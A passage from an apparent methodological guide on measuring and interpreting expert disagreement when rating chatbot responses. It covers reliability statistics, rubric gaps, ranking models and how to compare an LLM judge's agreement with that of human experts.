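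Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. Fewer may be enough when the systems are far apart. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, had its judge score 200 examples per task ten times. The variation between repeats was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

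Under the slip model, an unstable judge limits agreement with experts. Suppose an expert slips 3% of the time and a judge departs from its majority verdict 14% of the time. Even if their settled preferences were identical, they would agree on only about 84% of two-way choices. If the laboratory used the majority of 11 runs, which matches the judge's settled verdict about 95% of the time, the limit would rise to 92%.

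## Finding out why experts disagree

If each pharmacist repeats 94% of her verdicts when the hospital shows her the same conversations again, slips would account for about four disagreements in the 74 conversations where both pharmacists had a preference. They disagreed in 12, so the hospital would still have about eight to explain.

How the hospital should respond depends on why the pharmacists disagree. If one overlooked a dose, the hospital can ask her to look again. If she noticed the dose but considers it less important than her colleague does, more training may only teach her to hide her opinion.

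### Mistakes and differences of standards

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, which researchers can usually fix. It calls disagreement "signal" when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience to do the task, and it recommends recording and studying this kind of disagreement.

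In many of these cases, the hospital can tell a mistake from a difference in standards by showing each pharmacist the other's reason and checking that both accept the same facts. A pharmacist who then withdraws her verdict had probably made a mistake. If both keep their verdicts, they probably have different standards. Some people change their verdicts out of politeness, so the hospital should leave names off the reasons and also show each pharmacist some reasons that support her own verdicts.

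Vague criteria make it harder to tell why experts disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task and the raters, and notes that these sources interact. When a criterion leaves something open, experts rely on their own values to decide it. They can then defend their verdicts on principle, even though a clearer criterion might have led them to agree.

### Averages first, then items

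The easiest check is to compare the experts' average scores on each criterion. For pairwise comparisons, the hospital can count how often each pharmacist preferred each chatbot or called a tie. The two pharmacists had identical totals, and each flagged ten responses as dangerous. Their disagreements therefore can't be because one generally favoured chatbot A more or was more cautious.

A difference in averages can also mislead. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners scored the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar-exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10. One examiner averaged 4.7 and the other two 6.3. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among all three and 0.76 without the strict examiner, so a hasty analyst might have replaced that examiner.

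But leaving out three of the answers and keeping all the examiners raised alpha to 0.73. All three answered the same question, and each reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides it. The strict examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the others gave them between 6 and 8. Under the official grading rules, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 with good reasoning, but the rules don't cover a missing citation. On the other 12 answers, the strict examiner's average was only about 0.7 points below the others'.

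Removing the worst disagreements raises alpha in any study, and with 15 answers these figures are very rough (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 runs from -0.09 to 0.71). The omission shared by the three answers is better evidence of a gap in the rules. An LLM judge would not have helped find the gap. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models score the answers, and none consistently scored those three as low as the strict examiner did.

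The hospital should therefore sort the pharmacists' disagreements by topic, criterion, chatbot and difference in length, and do the same for the conversations on which they agreed. Suppose B's response was at least twice as long as A's in seven of the 12 conversations (58%) where the pharmacists preferred different chatbots, and Pharmacist 1 chose the shorter response in all seven. If B's response was also that long in 36 of the 62 conversations (58%) on which they agreed, length would not distinguish the disagreements from the agreements. If it was that long in only 15 of the 62 (24%), it would be worth asking the pharmacists whether length affected their choices.

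The safety flags should be examined in the same way. Each pharmacist flagged six responses that her colleague passed. Suppose Pharmacist 2 flagged all six of hers for missing warnings rather than wrong advice. The on-screen question, "Could following this advice harm the patient?", leaves unclear whether an omission counts, so the pharmacists may have interpreted it differently.

### Missing information

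Next, the hospital should check whether the pharmacists had enough information. The largest set of evidence on this is Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, a test of AI responses to health questions. It contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of one response and one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two judges. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

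In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The table shows how often the judges disagreed.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only in medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times higher when information was missing or ambiguous than when there was no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Uncertainty in medical knowledge itself made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Physicians who would treat a patient differently may still agree that a response should state that the evidence is unsettled.

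Part of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the missing information. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of HealthBench cases about seeking context but only 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. If conversations with missing information more often came with criteria that are hard to judge, the 2.55 figure overstates how much extra information would reduce disagreement. Online workers in an experiment by Malaviya and colleagues agreed somewhat more after receiving context, which gives some independent support to the idea that missing information contributes to disagreement.

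Even so, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the gaps were filled.

To run this check on its own data, the hospital needs someone who has not seen the verdicts to mark every conversation that lacks an important fact, such as the user's kidney function. Suppose that person marks 20 of the 100. If the pharmacists disagreed on 11 of those 20 but only 21 of the other 80, missing facts are a plausible cause. The hospital can then add the facts, have both chatbots answer again, and ask for new verdicts.

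### What the HealthBench residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also split the variation in the physicians' judgements by source. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8%, the residual, as physicians reacting differently to particular cases and each physician's own inconsistency.

Differences in physicians' leniency account for only a small share of the disagreement, which suggests that retraining unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce it. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

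The interpretation of the residual is harder to accept, because the statistical model has no term for the case being judged. Suppose the criterion is whether a response tells the user to go to hospital, and two physicians agree that one response does and another doesn't. They don't disagree, but the model counts the difference between the responses as residual because neither the physicians nor the criterion explains it.

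The published figures allow a rough correction. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two judgements drawn at random from the whole collection would therefore differ with a probability of

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

Two physicians judging the same case differed with a probability of about 0.220. Chance-corrected agreement is then

1 − 0.220 / 0.354 = 0.38

If the residual were all disagreement, only the 15.8% for criteria would reflect agreement among the physicians, and this figure would be about 0.16.

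The same figures can split the residual variance of 0.148 into disagreement between judges on the same case and real differences between cases. For yes/no answers, the variance within a case is half the probability that two judges differ, so it is 0.110 here. Differences in leniency account for 0.004 of that, which leaves 0.106 for other disagreement between judges. The rest of the residual, about 0.042, reflects real differences between cases.

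| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 15.8% |
| Real differences between cases on the same criterion | about 23% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | about 59% |

Disagreement is still the largest part of the variation, but its share is closer to three-fifths than four-fifths. It is unknown how much of the 59% is individual physicians' own inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice.

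### Reading the written reasons

The hospital has to read the experts' reasons to find out why they disagree, because statistics can only show where they disagree. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare two answers to each of 140 questions from internet forums. People wrote most of the answers, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the rest. The experts gave 260 verdicts, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and explained each choice in about 170 words on average.

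Only four fields had more than one expert. With 20 questions per field, kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. In a sample of 50 reasons, 36 mentioned accuracy. Completeness decided 12, but ease of understanding decided the most verdicts.

Two physicists disagreed about an answer explaining how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once. The answer compared sound to ocean waves. One physicist rejected it because the two are different types of wave, while the other chose it because the comparison made the explanation easy to picture. In economics, an expert chose an answer about toll roads because it covered more of their uses, while a colleague preferred the other answer.

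Xu and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are not a failure by either expert, and that a single judgement of overall quality has little meaning. Their examples support this, but they did not count how many disagreements came from different priorities. A follow-up question would have shown whether the second physicist noticed the flaw in the comparison and forgave it, or missed it.

Experts' reasons are also worth reading when the experts agree. Two biologists preferred the same answer about how sperm cells form, one because it had a clearer example and the other because it was more thorough. They might have disagreed if the more thorough answer had lacked an example.

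Two people at the hospital can sort the pharmacists' reasons separately and then compare their results. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) provides a starting list of causes, based on 100 disagreements from each preference dataset it examined. The causes include questions open to several interpretations, differences of taste in length or style, refusals to answer, and errors. The hospital should add a category for cases where the pharmacists imagined different patients.

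When a pharmacist gives a vague reason for her verdict, a record of what she read can help. Raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) often stopped before the end of the response they rejected and were more likely to reread the one they chose, but reading less was not associated with more disagreement. An unread paragraph is therefore a reason to ask the pharmacist about her verdict, but not enough reason to discard it.

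### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Interviews take the most time and allow the most direct questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with ratings by three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about ten kinds of risk, such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and continued drug use. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models each answered 90 messages.

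The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on other responses. Each then rated all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives each psychiatrist's average and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist.

| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
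|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

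Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC only to between 0.22 and 0.56. These ICCs measure absolute agreement, and Jafari and colleagues don't report the consistency version, which ignores differences in how strictly the psychiatrists rate.

To find where the psychiatrists disagreed most, the researchers calculated how far the three psychiatrists' ratings were, on average, from their mean. The distance was 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations and about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, 0.56 for delusions and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists therefore disagreed substantially about every topic. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where safety mattered most, which is roughly true, but the topics differed by at most 0.14 points.

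The boundaries factor covered whether a response made the model's limits clear and recommended professional help when needed. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those (96%) a 2. The second percentage adds little to the first, since C gave almost every response a 2 regardless of A's score.

In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could drive people away. C stressed that a response might suit one culture and be wrong for another, and that the model has no information about how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to.

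Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled. They argue that further discussion could not resolve it unless someone gave up a clinical philosophy, and that averaging the ratings produces a score that matches nobody's judgement. B told them that there is no objective test for a good response.

### Principle or an undefined criterion

The score descriptions for boundaries suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many responses could fit neither the description of a 2 nor that of a 4. A 2 was for a response that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 was for a response that clearly stated the model's role and recommended professional care when warranted. A model might advise the user to see a psychiatrist and make no diagnosis, but never mention that it is an AI.

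The interviews fit this explanation closely. Expert C gave high scores only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Expert A thought a response had set suitable boundaries if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Like the Thai examiners, both had a reasonable way of scoring a response that the scale didn't cover.

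Some of the statistical arguments that the three psychiatrists each had a coherent outlook are also weak. Alpha for boundaries was -0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But large differences in the psychiatrists' average scores can make alpha negative on their own, and the small positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists agreed slightly on how to rank the responses.

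The researchers also describe C as consistently the strictest, and say C saw the responses as more harmful and less helpful than the others did. But 5 meant no harm on the harm scales, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the least harm in the responses, unless C used the scales in reverse. When the boundaries factor is excluded, C's average over the other seven factors is 3.85, slightly above B's 3.79.

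The undefined criterion doesn't explain all of the disagreement. C's average for empathy was 1.25 points below A's, although the empathy scale had no obvious omissions, and the ICC was below 0.30 on every factor. Other problems with the scales may have contributed. Ratings for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished between them. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, so B seems to have treated them as nearly the same question. Most harm scores were also near the top of the scale, which lowers the ICC.

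C's demand for a disclaimer also has a serious argument behind it. If a model can't know who is reading, it may owe every user a reminder of what it is. A clearer scale would not make A accept that argument. But it could separate the facts from the values by asking three questions:

- Does the response state that it comes from an AI or that it is not a professional?
- Does it recommend professional help where the user needs it?
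- If it does the second but not the first, is that acceptable?

The psychiatrists could answer the questions without giving up their clinical philosophies, and they would probably agree almost completely on the first and fairly well on the second. If A and C then disagreed on the third, the researchers would have clear evidence of a difference of principle.

The most likely account of the disagreement about boundaries combines both explanations: the scale left a gap, and each psychiatrist filled it according to their own values. The broader claim that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not try a better scale. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. The interviews took place after the rating, and people can sincerely explain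 a past decision with reasons they did not have at the time.

### Why other clinicians agreed

The clinicians who tested VERA-MH, the rubric for chatbots' responses to people at risk of suicide, reached an alpha of 0.77. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of 0.15 for their psychiatrists when they pooled all eight factors. Both groups had professional training and judged similarly serious material, but the studies differed in nearly every other respect.

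| | VERA-MH | The psychiatrists |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 30 items describing specific behaviour, which determine the ratings | Written descriptions of five levels for each factor, often combining several qualities |
| Response that never mentions being an AI | "Suboptimal but low potential for harm" | No matching level if the response also recommends professional care |
| Scale | Three grades and "not relevant" | 1 to 5 |
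| Material | 90 whole conversations about suicide risk | 360 single responses about ten kinds of risk |
| Raters | Six clinicians from one company | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different specialties and outlooks |
| Preparation | Training, practice and feedback after every 30 conversations | One 90-minute session |
| Main measure | Alpha that treats all disagreements equally, pooled over five aspects of safety | ICC for each factor |

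No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so nobody knows which matter most. The measure is probably a minor cause, since the gap remains large when both studies use a pooled alpha, though not the same version of it. The choice of raters could matter a great deal, because Jafari and colleagues wanted psychiatrists with different outlooks.

There is indirect evidence that the rubric affects how much experts agree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, experts judging the same 50 conversations agreed much more on some criteria than on others. Their median kappa was 0.69 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, but 0.39 for whether the supporter validated that person's emotions.

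A specific rubric can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. A clinician with C's views could apply VERA-MH's rule about disclaimers perfectly and still consider it far too lenient. The 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can apply the rules in similar ways, but not that they would have chosen them. Bentley and colleagues report that, even with the rules, two clinicians disagreed 34% of the time about whether a chatbot had guided the user to human care. They suggest clarifying the relevant definitions.

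One direct test would be to split a new panel of psychiatrists at random into two groups. One group would rate the 360 responses on the original scales, and the other would answer specific yes/no questions about the same responses. Much higher agreement in the second group would suggest that the rubric was a source of the disagreement. Low agreement in both groups would greatly strengthen the case that psychiatrists have deep differences.

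### What each pattern calls for

The hospital can use the following table to decide what to do about the disagreements it finds.

| What the hospital finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One expert scores lower by about the same amount on every criterion | Strictness | Compare each score with that expert's average. Retrain with scored examples if the study has a pass mark. |
| An expert withdraws a verdict after seeing a fact she had missed | A slip | Shorten the sessions, and retrain her if it happens often. |
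| Disagreements cluster on one criterion, and the experts describe the same facts but score them differently | An undefined criterion | Define the missing case or split the criterion, then test it on new conversations. |
| Disagreements cluster where the conversation lacks a fact | Missing information | Give the fact to the experts and the chatbots, and collect new responses and verdicts. |
| Both experts keep their verdicts after seeing each other's reasons, and repeat them weeks later | Different standards | Report the experts' results separately, with their reasons, and recruit more experts to see how common each view is. |
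| Disagreements are scattered, and both experts call them close | Responses of similar quality | Leave the verdicts as they are. |

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start judging. The pharmacists could each write a few lines on whether they would rather give a patient a short answer or a complete one. The hospital could then check whether their verdicts match what they wrote. A match would be better evidence that they were applying a standard than an explanation given afterwards.

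Suppose the hospital interviews both pharmacists about the 12 conversations in which they preferred different chatbots, mixed with 12 in which they agreed. In four of the disagreements, one pharmacist withdraws her verdict because she had overlooked something. Two more depend on facts missing from the conversations. In the other six, Pharmacist 1 wants the patient to read and remember the main point, Pharmacist 2 wants every relevant warning included, and neither changes her mind.

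In those six conversations, the pharmacists differ over how much a patient should have to read, and more training would not resolve that. The hospital can report the disagreement and ask patients how much of each response they read and remembered. For the safety flags, it should add a sentence to the rubric on when a missing warning counts as dangerous, then have both pharmacists judge new responses.

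The hospital should keep the original verdicts and their kappa of 0.47. If the pharmacists reconsider only the conversations on which they disagreed, agreement can only rise, even if they change their verdicts at random. The corrected verdicts may be useful for choosing a chatbot, but testing whether the pharmacists now agree more requires new conversations.

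## Deciding what the judgements can support

The pharmacists disagreed on 32 of the 100 conversations, and the hospital still has to choose a chatbot. Its choice could still be sound because it will be based on all 200 verdicts together. Whether those verdicts are enough depends on what the hospital wants to conclude from them.

### A sound ranking from unreliable verdicts

Suppose pharmacists prefer chatbot A in 60% of conversations and chatbot B in the rest. Someone who chose a chatbot based on a single verdict would pick B 40% of the time. With 100 independent verdicts, a majority would favour A about 97% of the time.

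*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern among professional translators. The translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. For each document, three translators marked every system's version. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely two translators' rankings of the systems matched.

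| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings from a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Rankings from all documents that both translators marked | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The translators into Chinese agreed less on single documents but more on the overall ranking, so agreement on items does not reliably predict agreement on systems. Some of the systems also differed widely in quality, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce. Ranking two chatbots of similar quality would take many more judgements.

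### The interval around a preference score

A's preference score is the share of conversations it won, with each tie counted as half a win. For either pharmacist, that is (52 + 8) / 100 = 0.60. If a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, the variance of a single verdict is

0.52 × 1² + 0.16 × 0.5² − 0.60² = 0.20

The standard error for one pharmacist is √(0.20 / 100) = 0.045, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.69. To narrow it, the hospital could pay for 100 more verdicts, either from the second pharmacist on the same conversations or from the first pharmacist on new ones.

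| Design | Verdicts | 95% interval for A's score |
|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist, 100 conversations | 100 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Two pharmacists, the same 100 conversations | 200 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| One pharmacist, 200 conversations | 200 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

New conversations help more because the second pharmacist's verdicts partly repeat the first's. If the 100 conversations happen to include many that suit A, both pharmacists will favour A too often. In the table of verdicts, 0.115 of the variance of 0.20 is common to both pharmacists and comes from differences between the conversations. The other 0.085 is particular to each pharmacist. With k pharmacists who all judge the same n conversations, the standard error is

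√((0.115 + 0.085 / k) / n)

Adding pharmacists reduces only the second part. Even an unlimited number of pharmacists like these two, all judging the same 100 conversations, would leave an interval of 0.53 to 0.67, which is wider than the interval from one pharmacist judging 200 conversations.

Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulating repeated studies from their translators' ratings. For a fixed budget, they recommend collecting one rating per item and using as many items as possible. They also recommend having the same person rate every system's output for a given input and dividing the work equally among raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that the best use of a budget depends on the measure. More items helped most when the researchers counted how often one system beat another, while more raters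 per item helped most when they measured each system's average distance from human scores.

The hospital is counting wins, so it should spend most of its money on new conversations. It still needs a second pharmacist to judge some of them, because it can't measure agreement between pharmacists from one verdict per conversation.

### Whether other pharmacists would choose A

All three intervals show how much the results might vary if the same pharmacists judged other conversations. They don't account for differences between pharmacists, which matter because the hospital's patients will depend on advice that many pharmacists would have to endorse.

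If pharmacists differ in how often they prefer A, with a standard deviation of 0.08, some would prefer A in 70% of conversations and others in only half. This variation adds 0.08² / k to the variance of the score, where k is the number of pharmacists, and that term shrinks only as k grows.

| Design | Interval for these pharmacists | Interval for pharmacists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Two pharmacists, 100 conversations | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
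| Two pharmacists, 1,000 conversations | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Eight pharmacists, 100 conversations | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.69 |

With only two pharmacists, even 1,000 conversations wouldn't be enough to tell whether pharmacists in general prefer A. Eight pharmacists and 100 conversations would be barely enough. The advice to favour new conversations therefore holds only once the panel is large enough. Riley and colleagues' simulated studies all drew on the same six or seven translators for each language, so they couldn't show how the ranking would change with a different group.

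The two pharmacists' identical scores are only weak evidence that scores vary little between pharmacists. If the standard deviation were 0.08, two pharmacists would still score within 0.05 of each other about a third of the time.

With a larger panel, the hospital can estimate the wider interval by bootstrapping pharmacists as well as conversations. For each draw, the analyst picks 100 conversations and eight pharmacists, both with replacement, and calculates A's score from those pharmacists' verdicts on those conversations.

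*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* tested this method on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The researchers simulated one model that matched the raters and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, ignoring who had given each rating made the evidence for a difference in accuracy look stronger than it was, with a p-value of 0.019 instead of the 0.045 they got when they sampled whole raters and kept each person's ratings together.

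Resampling the pharmacists can't make up for having only two in the study. Half of the draws would contain the same pharmacist twice, and the resampling would understate the variance between pharmacists by half on average. The hospital should either recruit more pharmacists or state that its result applies only to these two.

A small panel can even rank two systems in the wrong order. *ReproHum #0927-03* (Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2024) repeated a study in which crowd workers compared the fluency of text from five systems. With 20 raters per pair instead of three, one of the four comparisons between systems reversed. The larger panel judged only 120 of the 960 pairs, so the choice of pairs may have contributed to the reversal.

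### Ranking many chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model

If the hospital had twelve candidates, some pairs of chatbots might have only a few comparisons and others none. The Bradley-Terry model, which also produced the style coefficients for MedArena, can still compare them because it gives each chatbot a strength. Software finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Without the terms for style, the difference in strength between two chatbots is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. A's score of 0.60 against B therefore corresponds to a difference of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If B also scores 0.60 against a third chatbot, C, then A is 0.81 stronger than C, and the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

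Public leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, on which a difference of 0.41 in strength is about 70 points. On SciArena in January 2026, OpenAI's o3 led the second-placed model by 25 points. On the usual scale, that means o3 would win only about 54% of their comparisons.

The basic model does not allow for ties, so Zhao and colleagues enter every SciArena vote twice and count half of the tied votes as wins for each side. An analyst who does this has to resample the original votes, because resampling the copies as separate votes would make the intervals about 30% too narrow.

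The model also has no term for the rater, so it treats all voters as interchangeable. Suppose half the pharmacists prefer A 90% of the time and the other half prefer B 90% of the time. The model gives A and B equal strength, as it would if every pharmacist had tossed a coin. If more of the first group happen to vote, A moves up the ranking even though nobody's opinion has changed.

One remedy is to fit the rating model separately for each group of experts. This can reveal differences that an overall ranking hides, but it leaves fewer votes for each rating. In SciArena, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came fourth overall but first in healthcare. However, it had only 215 comparisons across all fields, and a rating based on about 50 votes can easily be 100 points too high or too low.

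Another problem is that votes from the same person are not independent. Wu and colleagues collected an average of 4.4 preferences per clinician on MedArena. Resampling whole clinicians in the bootstrap, with all their votes, avoids treating one clinician's votes as if they came from different people.

The remaining assumption is that the chatbots can be ranked in a single order. This fails if experts consistently prefer chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A. An analyst can check the assumption by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair of chatbots with the observed one.

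### Ways of combining judgements

When experts disagree about a response, the hospital can combine their judgements in several ways.

| Method | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Three or more experts answer a factual question, such as whether the response names the right dose. | Two experts with the same habit outvote the third every time. |
| Mean score | The experts share a standard and differ through slips or strictness. | The mean can describe a view that no expert holds. |
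| Discussion until they agree | One expert may have missed a fact. | The more senior or more stubborn expert may win. |
| Separate results for each expert or group | The experts apply different standards. | Each result rests on fewer verdicts, and someone still has to choose. |

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the study's author labelled 50 chatbot responses. The author and one clinician agreed so closely that the majority verdict mostly matched the author's, so the study used the two clinicians' separate labels as its main standard.

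Averages are misleading when experts split into two camps. If five pharmacists give a response 5 out of 5 and five others give it 1, the mean is 3, the same as for a response that all ten scored 3. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the three psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries and disclaimers. Publishing how many experts gave each score avoids this problem.

Extra raters correct most slips. If every pharmacist has the same standard and slips 6% of the time, one pharmacist gives the right verdict in 94% of cases, and a majority of three in 99%.

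Now suppose that 60% of pharmacists put brevity first and 40% put completeness first, and that the two responses differ in exactly these qualities. With the same rate of slips, each randomly chosen pharmacist picks the short response with a probability of

0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.59

When about three in five pharmacists prefer one of two responses, the majority of a three-person panel picks that response 63% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel picks it 96% of the time. The larger panel almost certainly identifies the more common standard, but adding raters does not reduce the share of pharmacists, about two in five, who would recommend the other response.

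The experts can settle by discussion what to do about a particular response, but the agreement figures should still come from their original verdicts.

### Experts as the yardstick for an LLM judge

An LLM judge could grade thousands of conversations for the hospital if its verdicts were close enough to the pharmacists'. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared two chatbots' answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

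When instructed to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, it agreed with them 64% and 60% of the time. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. The four-point gain from the instruction is probably one question out of 25 in each field. An agreement of 17 out of 25 (68%) has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 83%.

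Zhao and colleagues built a much larger test, SciArena-Eval, from 2,000 votes in which a researcher had picked a winner. The best judge, o3, picked the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two SciArena experts agreed 82% of the time, but on a different sample that included ties. The pharmacists' agreement rose from 68% to 84% when the hospital dropped ties. The SciArena experts might also have agreed more often without ties, so the gap between them and o3 may be larger than 17 points.

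Newer models have replaced all of these judges. Two comparisons from 2026 report both how well the experts agreed with each other and how well the judge agreed with the experts. *LexPilot* tests chatbots that give legal advice in China, and *The Alien Space of Science* concerns AI systems that propose and carry out research.

| Study | Task | Judge | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
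|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Classify 300 results from legal consultations | DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3% | 92.7% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Choose the better report in 10 pairs | GPT-5.5 | 58% | 68% |

A judge's rate of agreement with experts means little without the experts' rate of agreement with each other on the same items. GPT-5.5 agreed 68% of the time with people who compared research reports, as often as GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians in 2024. The people comparing reports agreed with each other less often than that, and the dietitians more often. The 92.7% in *LexPilot* is much higher, but it is slightly below the agreement among its experts. Its tasks involved questions with fairly definite answers, such as whether a client had supplied enough information.

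*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between LLM judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so a judge that correlates highly with experts may still be unsuitable for applying a pass mark.

### When a judge seems to beat the experts

GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants more often than they agreed with each other, which sounds impossible if the participants are the standard. Suppose 70% of experts prefer the first report in a pair. Two experts will agree with a probability of

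0.70² + 0.30² = 58%

A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with 70% of the judgements. The observed 58% and 68% are close to these values. GPT-5.5 picked the more popular report on 8 of the 10 pairs, which doesn't show that it understood the reports better than the experts did. With 10 pairs, the interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

Averaging the experts has a similar effect, because an average contains less random error than one person's scores. *What Users Cannot See* warns that agreement with an average can exceed the agreement between two experts even if the judge is no better than they are. There is a simple correction. If two experts' scores correlate at r, an equally good new expert should correlate with the average of k experts at

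r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies this formula to that study, which averaged two experts' scores, and to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, which used the median of three experts' scores. Both report weighted kappas, and treating these kappas as correlations is an approximation.

| Quality judged | Two experts | Expected for one more expert | LLM judge |
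|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing the user | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframing the problem | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 and 0.65 |
| Empathic communication, median of 21 criteria | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The judge in the last row was probably somewhat worse than an expert. Its 0.60 is close to the experts' 0.58, but a fourth expert of the same quality should have reached about 0.68. The two judges in the other study also did worse than another expert should have on soothing and reframing. They did better than expected on endorsement, but the experts' own agreement there is very uncertain. The researchers had also used one judge's endorsement scores to choose a wide range of responses, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

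The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compare the judge with one expert at a time. The hospital would calculate how often the judge agrees with Pharmacist 1 and with Pharmacist 2 on the 100 conversations, and compare both figures with the pharmacists' 68%. This requires a fair number of conversations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert on 30 documents and found the agreement scores too uncertain to rely on.

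### Why matching the experts is not enough

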